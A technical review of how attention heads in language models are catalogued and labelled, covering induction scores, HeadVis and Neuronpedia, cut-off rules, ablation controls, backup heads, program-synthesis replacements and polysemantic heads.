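Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows a single score for every head in about 40 open models, measuring induction on repeated random tokens. Each model has its own heatmap, with layers on one axis, head numbers on the other and colour showing the score.

The page is undated, but it uses the name EasyTransformer for Nanda's software library, which was renamed TransformerLens in 2022. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the new name and links to the heatmaps, so the mosaic almost certainly dates from 2022.

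A catalogue like this takes little code. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* repeats ten blocks of 50 random tokens and averages each head's attention 49 positions back. It then runs nearly the same code on a second model by changing the model's name. The resulting heatmaps show which heads score high, but they include no examples of what those heads do on ordinary text. A high-scoring head could even be what Nanda's glossary calls an anti-induction head, which attends like an induction head but suppresses the token it attends to.

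### How HeadVis builds its pages

HeadVis, which Anthropic published in May 2026, combines several metrics with examples from ordinary text. Its pipeline runs once for each model:

1. Run the model on a dataset and read each head's attention patterns.
2. Calculate the head's metrics, such as its induction and previous-token scores.
3. Sort the texts by how strongly the head activates on them, divide them into ten groups and take samples from each group.
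4. Store the larger attention weights for each sample and discard the rest.
5. Project the head's queries, keys, values and outputs onto a map, where separate clusters may indicate separate behaviours.
6. Save the results as data files, including one for each head.

The web pages read these files, so a site can display thousands of heads without running a model. Analyzing new text that a user types in requires a server that runs the model.

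In step 3, a head's activation on a text is its largest attention weight outside the first row and column of the attention pattern. If these were included, an idle head that gave the first token nearly all its attention would look fully active on every text. A head that uses a later newline as a sink could still look active.

Step 4 keeps the files small. A 256-token text has 32,896 attention weights per head, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Keeping the ten largest in each row would leave about 2,500. HeadVis stores each weight with a cell number, calculated as query position × text length + key position. Counting from zero, attention from position 100 to position 40 has the number 100 × 256 + 40 = 25,640. But nobody can fully recalculate the scores from the stored samples, because the small weights are missing. Those weights matter most for heads that spread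 their attention widely.

The open-source release, which Luger and colleagues do not maintain, contains the web interface and a specification for the data. They left the code that runs the model as a skeleton and suggest asking Claude to complete it for a particular model and dataset. Two catalogues in the HeadVis format may therefore use different code to extract attention, which could cause some of the differences between their scores.

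### Neuronpedia's collection

Neuronpedia's HeadVis pages, which Lin and Chanin announced in June 2026, cover more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The pages all use text from pile-uncopyrighted, a version of the Pile (a large public text collection) with copyrighted material removed. Using one dataset makes the models easier to compare, although their tokenizers still differ.

Each head's page has its own address, made up of the model's name, the layer and the head number, so a paper can link directly to the head it discusses. Other websites can embed the page. Researchers can download the metrics and sample texts from folders named after the model and dataset.

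Neuronpedia's home page, whose latest post is from August 2026, lists 40 models across all the site's tools. It doesn't give a more recent total for heads than the June figures.

The total may include some heads without an ordinary attention pattern. Lin and Chanin count 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, eight in each of 24 layers. If this model follows the usual Qwen3.5 design, only a quarter of those heads, or 48, have a pattern to score.

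Users can search for heads with a finder that ranks them by induction score, previous-token score, self attention or attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. In bits, the entropy of a row is −Σ A log₂ A, which is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 3 if eight tokens share it equally.

All four metrics are pattern scores, and the list has no duplicate-token score.

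The finder ranks heads but does not assign roles, so the top head for induction could turn out to be an anti-induction head. Luger and colleagues call the induction score a proxy metric and use it to choose heads for closer study. They then read examples and trace which features of the text drive the head's attention and output.

### Turning scores into labels

A catalogue that assigns labels needs a rule for deciding which scores are high enough. One option is to label the top k heads for each role. The finders on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* and *Olmo-3-1025-7B* pages both open with a list of eight heads. Eight is 0.16% of the Llama model's 5,120 heads but 0.8% of the Olmo model's 1,024. A top-k rule also labels k heads even if none of them has the role, so you can't use the number of labels to tell whether one model has more induction heads than another.

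With a fixed cut-off, the number of labelled heads can vary. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly 30, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3. Some scored as high as 0.98, so a single label would cover both strong and fairly weak heads. The same cut-off can also be stricter under one scoring formula than another. The paper's test repeated a random sequence four times, and under the plain average that Olsson and colleagues described, even a perfect head could score only 0.5 on that text.

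Fixed cut-offs work especially badly on short texts. The tutorial *05 induction heads* applied a cut-off of 0.3 to a model with 512 heads, using only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and labelled 510 of them first-token heads. On a ten-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token 0.21 of its attention on average, or 0.29 if the average included the first row. Many of the 510 heads may well have been using the first token as a sink, but this test could barely distinguish them from heads with no preference.

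Some rules compare heads with one another instead. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes two that researchers have used for vision-language models, which process images as well as text. One labels a head if its attention to the image is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for its layer. This works poorly in small layers. If one head in a layer of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, the first is 2.65 standard deviations above the average by NumPy's default formula and 2.47 by PyTorch's, so the choice of software library could decide whether the head gets a label. If two of the eight heads score 1 and the others score 0, neither qualifies under either formula. Even in a layer of 32, no more than four heads can pass, however many have the role.

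The other rule plots the scores from highest to lowest, draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and puts the cut-off where the curve is furthest from the line. This works well if a few heads clearly stand out. If the scores decline smoothly, the rule still produces a cut-off, but that cut-off has little meaning.

Researchers can also base the cut-off on the chance level, which they can estimate by scoring attention to randomly chosen targets, as Xu did. This adjusts for the length of the text. But if the cut-off is the 99th percentile of chance scores, about 51 of 5,120 heads would pass by chance, so a catalogue of a large model needs a stricter cut-off.

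The invented example below applies two of these rules to the same six heads. The first rule labels every head that scores at least 0.3 for a role, and the second labels the two highest-scoring heads for each role.

| Head | Previous-token score | Induction score | Cut-off of 0.3 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H3 | 0.85 | 0.02 | Previous-token | Previous-token |
| L4H1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Induction | None |
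| L5H0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Induction | Induction |
| L5H6 | 0.04 | 0.70 | Induction | Induction |
| L7H2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | None | Previous-token |
| L8H5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | None | None |

The first rule yields three induction heads and one previous-token head, while the second yields two of each. A reader who saw only the labels might think the heads came from two different models.

### Several labels, or none

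Some heads qualify for more than one role. The tutorial also labelled 12 heads as previous-token heads. With the 510 first-token labels, that makes 522 labels for 512 heads, so at least ten heads had both. Keeping only each head's highest-scoring label would have hidden this overlap. A catalogue can list every label a head qualifies for, although the counts for each role will then add up to more than the number of heads.

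The wording of a label should also match the evidence. Pinier and colleagues named two groups of heads after repetition and novelty, but cautioned that the names describe attention profiles, "not established computational functions". Similarly, "high induction score" is a safer label than "induction head" if nobody has tested the head's output.

An unlabelled head may still have an important role. *Gaze Heads* ranked heads by where they attend while a model describes a comic strip. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared the top 100 with heads that it had linked to different steps of a related task. The top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that attend to the next panel (about three would be expected by chance), but none of the 16 heads involved in choosing which language to answer in.

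Catalogues should therefore keep unlabelled heads in the table with their scores. It also helps to separate heads that scored low on every test from heads that nobody could test, such as those in linear-attention layers.

### What an entry needs to document

Researchers can reproduce a score only if they know how it was calculated. The table lists the details they need and compares them with Neuronpedia's downloads and the HeadVis README, which explains HeadVis's code and data format.

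| Detail | Why it matters | HeadVis and Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | The weights behind a name can change | Downloads give the model's name; the README mentions no revision |
| Tokenizer settings | A start marker shifts every later token | Not mentioned in the README |
| Prompts | Heads behave differently on different texts | Downloads name the dataset and include sample texts |
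| Context length | Chance levels and possible distances depend on it | Needed to decode the stored attention |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can move a head across a cut-off | Not mentioned in the README |
| Library version | Updates can change a model's internal values | Not mentioned in the README |
| Score definition | Different formulas give different numbers | The HeadVis paper defines the induction score; the README leaves detailed specifications to comments in the code |

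HeadVis already writes a general settings file for each catalogue, which would be a natural place for the missing details.

A model's name is often not enough to identify its weights. The TransformerLens notebook lists copies of GPT-2 small and medium that Stanford trained from five random seeds, with 600 saved checkpoints for each model, and a score could come from any of them. The Induction Mosaic has a similar problem because it includes several of Nanda's own models that were undocumented at the time.

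Numerical precision matters mainly near a cut-off. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.3 are about 0.002 apart. Averaging over many positions reduces the rounding error, but a head that scores 0.301 in one format could still score 0.299 in another. Library updates can have larger effects. For example, version 2.15.1 of TransformerLens fixed a problem with how Llama models encode position, and that problem could affect scores computed with earlier versions.

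The choice of prompts and the score definition can change a catalogue much more. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared lists of the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 heads. Lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The overlap fell to a median of 84 with a different collection of images, and to 55 with a different type of question. When the researchers measured attention from a different part of the prompt, only 49 heads stayed on the list. That is far more than the nine or so that two random lists would share, but about half the labels would still change. Repeating a test on more of the same data can therefore make a list look much more reliable than it is.

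Some of Neuronpedia's other pages already document more of these details. For example, its page for a feature in GPT-2 small (a direction in the residual stream found with a separate method) lists the dataset, number format and context size. It also shows that the examples came from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. A similar panel would be useful on the attention-head pages.

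## Testing whether a label is right

Even a well-documented score can lead to a wrong label, because it describes how a head behaves on a test text, and the model may not depend on that behaviour. Researchers mainly test a label by removing the head and checking whether the model loses the ability the label implies, or by replacing the head's attention pattern with one that follows the rule in the label and checking how well the model still works.

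### Ranking heads before removing them

Xu combined ranking, pattern scores and ablation in one procedure. It starts by ranking heads by how varied their outputs are, using the participation ratio. To calculate this ratio for one head, Xu ran the model on many texts, took the head's output at the tested position in each, and stacked the outputs into a matrix with one row per text. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent directions, each with a strength σᵢ. The ratio is then

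PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

A head that writes the same vector on every text scores 1, and a head that spreads its outputs evenly over four directions scores 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 2.2. Elsewhere, "participation ratio" often means 1 / Σ pᵢ², which gives about 1.9 for the same shares, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

Xu calculated the ratio at many points during training and added up the amounts by which it exceeded 1, weighting each by the growth in the logarithm of the tokens seen. This total favours heads whose outputs stay varied. Ranking heads by how much the ratio changed would work badly for the Pythia models. Their first-layer heads start with ratios of about 60, because their attention is still random, and fall to between 2 and 30.

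A high rank shows only that a head's output depends on the text. To find out what the head does, Xu scored it for the six attention patterns described earlier. Xu then ablated the selected heads as a group and compared the result with two other ablations. The matched-random control removes the same number of other heads from the same layers. The all-heads-in-layer bound removes every head in those layers to show the total damage that ablating heads there can do.

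### Removing six heads from a small model

Xu tried the procedure on a 124-million-parameter model with the same design as GPT-2 small. The model had to predict B after each of 2,000 texts with the structure A B … A.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Six of the highest-ranked heads | 0.85% |
| Matched random heads | 10.6% |
| All heads in the same three layers | 0% |

Removing the six heads caused a drop of about 15.3 percentage points, and the control caused a drop of 5.5, a ratio of about 2.8. Xu puts the ratio at about 4, which these figures don't support. The control may have been too harsh, though. In another experiment, Xu found at least five heads in this model above the induction cut-off, including L8H6, which was not among the six. The control removed three of the nine remaining heads in layer 8, so there was a one in three chance that it removed L8H6.

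Only three of the six heads were induction heads, and removing any one of these lowered the score by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered it by at most 1 point. The group result does not distinguish the two kinds, so without the individual ablations a reader might have given all six heads the same label.

### Calibrating the cut-off

Xu's cut-off for induction heads, a selectivity ratio of 50, comes from Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads and scored 3.7% on the same test. Removing six top-ranked heads reduced accuracy only to 2.1%. Removing all eight heads with a ratio of at least 100 reduced it to 0.1%, and removing all 11 with a ratio of at least 50 reduced it to zero. Only three of those 11 were among the top 30 in the participation ranking, so searching only the top 30 would have missed most of them. Xu lists no random control for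 this experiment, so some of the drop could come simply from removing more heads.

Xu then applied the cut-off to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Heads with a ratio of at least 50 | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
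| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 3 | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 0% | 1.30% |

The best cut-off differs between models. In OLMo 1B, a cut-off of 100 selects two heads and has the same effect. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reaches zero only after all 11 heads with a ratio of at least 10 are removed. A cut-off of 50 is therefore a reasonable default, but a catalogue that uses it will leave out some heads that contribute to induction.

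The chance-level floor, a ratio of 2, is useful as a first filter. It left 21% to 38% of heads for closer study, including every head with a ratio of at least 10. The labels are moderately stable. About a fifth of the previous-token and self labels changed with the position scored, mostly from one of these labels to the other. Induction labels were not checked this way because the induction target exists only at particular positions.

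### When accuracy starts near zero

The three larger models rarely pass the induction test even when intact. Their scores correspond to 81, 20 and 96 correct answers on 2,000 texts. Removing OLMo 1B's three induction heads reduced the count from 20 to 1, but removing three random heads raised it to 44, a larger change than the effect Xu was trying to measure. In OLMoE, removing the random heads lowered the score by 3.5 points and removing the induction heads lowered it by 4.8, which is not much more.

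The models do perform some induction on this test, since random guessing would be right only about once in 10,000 tries. But accuracy reflects only the few texts on which they succeed. Xu's stronger evidence for OLMoE comes from ordinary web text, at positions where the correct next token had appeared earlier. There, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much.

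A continuous measure, such as the correct token's log-probability, can detect damage that accuracy misses. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small an arithmetic task on which it scored 0% and a copying task on which it scored 99.5%. Log-probability could change on both tasks, even though accuracy could not fall on the first and the model could become much less confident on the second without changing its answer.

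The same problem appears in Xu's (2026) follow-up, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. In one task, the models had to complete a sentence about an event by giving an end year later than its start year. Removing five selected heads from OLMo 1B reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years fell from about 5 to 3. Measuring only accuracy would have made these heads seem unimportant.

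### How many random controls are enough

A single random control can be badly unrepresentative. As a control for removing the 11 heads with a ratio of at least 10 in Pythia 1B, Xu removed one matched-random set of heads, and accuracy on the induction test rose from 4% to 36%. In eight more draws, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% and averaged 8%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation, and recommends at least five draws whenever a control has a large or surprising effect. The follow-up used ten draws for each test.

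Huang measured the effect of removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once, then averaged the results within random sets of five, so drawing 1,000 sets for each control took almost no extra computation. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. In the test half, removing one of these heads reduced the correct answer's log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets in either control had as large an average effect. Because Huang never removed five heads together, the method cannot detect heads that compensate for one another's removal.

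Removing random heads from the same layer is a less informative control in the first layer, where many heads help to process the raw input. Xu tested OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Removing the five selected heads, all in the first layer, lowered performance by 80.5 points. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the drop therefore depended little on which five first-layer heads Xu removed.

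Heads that beat a random control matter more than most heads, but they may matter for nearly everything the model does. Huang also compared the selected heads' effects on copying and arithmetic. The heads mattered somewhat more for copying, but in a larger rerun, about 27% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the two tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem across six tasks and five models. For each task, they identified a set of important components and compared the damage from removing it with the damage from removing other tasks' sets. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Many of the components were whole feed-forward blocks, so the result may not apply equally to sets of attention heads alone. Still, a catalogue's tests of induction heads should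 also measure how removing them affects a task that needs no copying.

### Why setting a head to zero can mislead

Replacing a head's output with zeros gives later layers an input that they may never have received in training. Suppose a head's output on a text x is

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the text. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, setting the output to zero removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and removes only δ(x). Later layers may rely on μ as a constant, much as they would on a bias. Removing it can hurt the model even if the head carries no useful information about the text.

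Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), setting five heads of Llama 3.1 8B to zero reduced performance on a set of maths word problems by about 41%, and mean ablation of the same heads reduced it by about 36%. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. The choice of method made little difference for those five heads, but it may matter in other cases.

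Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why zero is not a neutral value. They studied how models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in one detail. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The midpoint, 4, carries no signal about which is which. Ahmad and colleagues place any new value v on a scale

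λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the twin's activation minus the original's. On the true statement, the original activation has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0 and the twin's activation has λ = −1. Setting the activation to zero gives 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4. The component now gives a much stronger "false" signal than it would on the false statement itself. Mean ablation usually lands closer to the midpoint, but it can still overshoot on pairs with very similar activations.

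A coding mistake can have an even larger effect. An ablation has to change a head's slice before the output projection mixes the heads. Huang found code that changed the slice afterwards and compared its scores for GPT-2 small's heads with those from a correct version. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### When other heads compensate

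Removing a head can have little effect because other parts of the model make up for it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined three heads that help GPT-2 small choose "Mary" in the Mary and John sentences. In the intact model, the logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the other name. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

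An ordinary ablation test would therefore underestimate both groups. The three main heads have backups, and the backups do little while the main heads are working. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already gone:

backup score = effect with the main heads removed − effect in the intact model.

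A head scores near zero if its effect is about the same in both cases, whether it is irrelevant or important. A backup scores high because its effect grows. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the score ranked the backup higher only about 40% of the time. The test therefore depends on removing the right heads first, and it cannot find backups for a head that nobody has identified.

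Researchers disagree about how models compensate when their main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups were already working against the main heads, and that removing the main heads weakens this opposition. They tested 81 neurons and other small components in four models, and 68 of them responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the main signal. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would have shown a sudden change. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task also responded in proportion, and all seven opposed the main signal. These results are good evidence for their account on these tasks, but the work on larger models covers only true-or-false judgements.

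The amount of compensation also varies between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. They compared models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. In Pythia 410M, the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, and the margin rose by about 0.05 logits. In Pythia 12B, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits.

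Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress a name the model is already about to predict. In the intact 410M model, these heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. When the signal for the name weakens, they suppress it less, which offsets more of the loss in the smaller model. A catalogue that ranked heads in both models by ablation damage could therefore make a head in the larger model look more important than a head in the smaller model that contributes equally.

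### When a helper looks like the head sought

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so removing either kind can stop induction. Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of the three larger models. Accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3% in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, none of the removed heads had passed the screen for induction. The results fit the two-step account of induction, but show that losing induction after an ablation is not enough to identify an induction head.

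Huang's experiment used a copying task of the form "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ . w₁ w₂ w₃", with w₄ as the answer. Induction heads should help with this task, but the five heads whose removal did the most damage were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. They did not include L5H5 or L6H9, the induction heads that scored highly in earlier tests of GPT-2 small. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction. Four of them are in the first two layers, so they may process the input in ways that many later heads need.

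A head can also have the expected attention pattern without helping with the task. Xu gave Pythia 1B prompts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in" and selected five heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the cities. Their pattern scores suggested that they retrieve the answer, but mean-ablating all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities.

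Even an improvement after ablation can be misleading. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss early and late in a text, and found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased it. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted both from general knowledge and from earlier text. If ablation makes the model worse at predicting these tokens from general knowledge, the earlier text can reduce the loss by more, so the measured difference grows even though the model has not become better at using context.

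### Replacing attention with a rule

Ablation can show that a head matters, but not how well its label describes it. For that, researchers can keep the head's OV circuit and replace only its attention pattern with the one that the label predicts. For a previous-token head, the new pattern puts all the attention on the token just before the current one. The result is easiest to read as a share of the loss that ablation would cause:

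share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss after replacement) / (loss after ablation − intact loss).

If the loss is 3.00 in the intact model, 3.20 after ablation and 3.07 after replacement, the rule recovers 0.13 / 0.20, or 65%.

In early results from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, this share was 99% for a previous-token head and about 65% for an induction head. By this test, "induction head" is a useful but incomplete description of what the head does.

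The measure doesn't test what the head writes, because the OV circuit stays in place. It also becomes unstable for heads whose removal hardly changes the loss, such as idle heads and heads with good backups, because the denominator is then close to zero. The two losses should therefore appear next to the percentage.

### Replacing heads with short programs

Writing a rule by hand for every head in a catalogue would take too long. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write the rules as short Python programs. They covered all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The process works as follows:

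1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record each head's attention pattern.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them in a prompt, along with the tokens they connect.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a program that takes a sentence and returns a full attention pattern, with every row summing to 1.
4. Compare the program's patterns with the real ones, show Claude the best and worst matches, and ask for one revision.
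5. Test every program on every head in the same model, and keep the best match for each head.

The programs can use standard tools for analysing grammar, so they can express rules such as attending from a verb to its subject. Hayes and colleagues spent about $150 on the whole set, or roughly nine cents per head.

To score a program, they divide the attention that the two patterns share by the attention that either one contains:

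overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the real pattern and Â is the program's. If one row is (0.8, 0.2) and the program predicts (0.6, 0.4), the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The average for the best programs was 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama, according to the main text. The appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and the paper does not explain the difference.

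For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. A fairly small library of rules may therefore cover many heads, which is encouraging for using programs as labels. But many of the high-scoring programs are very simple, and a large share mainly attend to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues then inserted the programs into the three text-generating models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16%. This is equivalent to an increase in loss of about 0.15. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce performance. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, giving a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, so modest losses could have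 gone unnoticed.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads, but their comparison with ablation suggests a more modest conclusion. In TinyLlama, setting the first quarter of the heads to zero raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs. On the question-answering benchmarks, the two methods gave nearly the same results until about a third of TinyLlama's heads, and half of GPT-2's, had been zeroed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the heads that are easiest to describe are largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model.

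The programs gave lower perplexity than zeros at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama, and after the first quarter of heads in TinyLlama, so they must preserve something useful about where those heads attend. Hayes and colleagues also tried programs from the wrong category, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% to 10% of heads. This comparison is weaker because a wrong program can make an idle head copy unwanted information into the residual stream, which does more harm than removing the head.

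## Heads that play several roles

Ablation and replacement tests check whether a head does what its label implies, but a head can pass them and still do unrelated things on other text. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, described earlier, found few specialized heads.

Ablations are also harder to interpret when a head plays several roles. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once. The resulting damage shows that the head matters, but not which lost function caused it.

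### Early evidence

One early example, from 2023, was head L1H4 in a four-layer attention-only model. Researchers examined about 5 million rows of its attention pattern from web text and code. The head most often attended to the last few tokens, but it sometimes performed induction. At an indented line break in code, it often attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

The researchers then wrote prompts for each behaviour. At the one position where that behaviour should help, they made the head attend only to the start marker.

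| Behaviour | Correct predictions, intact model | Correct predictions with the head idle at that position |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% | 80% |

Making the head idle at other positions had little effect. This design largely avoids the problem with ordinary ablation, because each test isolates one behaviour.

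In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for multiple roles in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, or features, often have a recognisable meaning, such as "the next token is probably 'board', because it followed this token earlier".

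The autoencoders worked on the 12 heads' outputs joined end to end, so each feature has 12 slices of 64 numbers, one per head. Kissane and colleagues calculated a head's share of a feature by dividing the length of its slice by the sum of all 12 slices' lengths. If one head's slice has length 0.6, two others have length 0.2 each and the rest are zero, that head's share is 60%.

They then read the ten features with the largest shares for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads have at least two roles. This estimate is rough because ten features may not cover all of a head's roles, so some of the 14 may be polysemantic too. A reader may also fail to notice what seemingly unrelated features have in common. For example, the features of L5H10 all tracked the topic of the text, so it might equally well have been described as a "context head",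 but the survey counted it as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated.

The autoencoder features of one polysemantic head, L10H2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. Kissane and colleagues checked this without the autoencoder by ablating each of the 12 heads in layer 10. Ablating L10H2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

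### A line-width head that also reads years

The HeadVis case studies include a particularly clear polysemantic head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that it helps the model keep track of line width. When Luger and colleagues browsed its attention patterns on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

- From a line break, the head attends to the previous line break. This is the behaviour that earlier research had described.
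- The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

These three behaviours could still come from a single mechanism in the head, because different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. Luger and colleagues therefore took the token pairs with the largest outputs and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. All three plots had a separate cluster for each behaviour. Such plots can mislead, since the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that determine attention. But the three behaviours also accounted for most of the examples examined, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is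 polysemantic.

When Luger and colleagues tested the year behaviour by changing the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples and the features involved had both suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues do not explain why it stops at 1986.

Standard pattern scores would describe this head badly. The pieces of a year or word are usually adjacent, so on ordinary text the head would partly score as a previous-token head. A test on random tokens would probably miss both behaviours, because random tokens would rarely form a year or a long word.

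### An answer-selection head with a broader role

Earlier work had also identified a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions, and plots of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

Luger and colleagues split the head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position, to find out what the head was matching. On a multiple-choice question, a feature indicating that the model was about to answer interacted with a feature for the correct answer, and the OV circuit then copied the answer's label. The head used different features in a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue. In all three cases, one feature marked content as relevant, the other indicated that the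 model was about to produce that content, and the head copied it.

The head could have one general role or many similar ones. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The head therefore seems to treat them as similar. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

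The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text. They are not fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and could not describe the role precisely enough to test it on the rest.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

A third head, in the middle layers, mostly attends between places, people and teams. Its choices initially look wrong. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attends to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

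Luger and colleagues tested this behaviour on 185 sentences that named five cities and stated that all were in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

The head does this by suppressing the cities that belong. Luger and colleagues computed its query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They then measured the cosine similarity between the queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

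| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| A country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

W_Q and W_K therefore turn a mild similarity into a strong mismatch. The foreign city gets the most attention because its score stays near zero while the others become negative. If the scores are 0 for the foreign city and −2 for each of the other four, a softmax over these five tokens gives the foreign city about 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%.

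The behaviour was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, 0.87 of the head's attention from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to an apparently unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related features there. The later head was therefore responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, which was not visible from the tokens alone.

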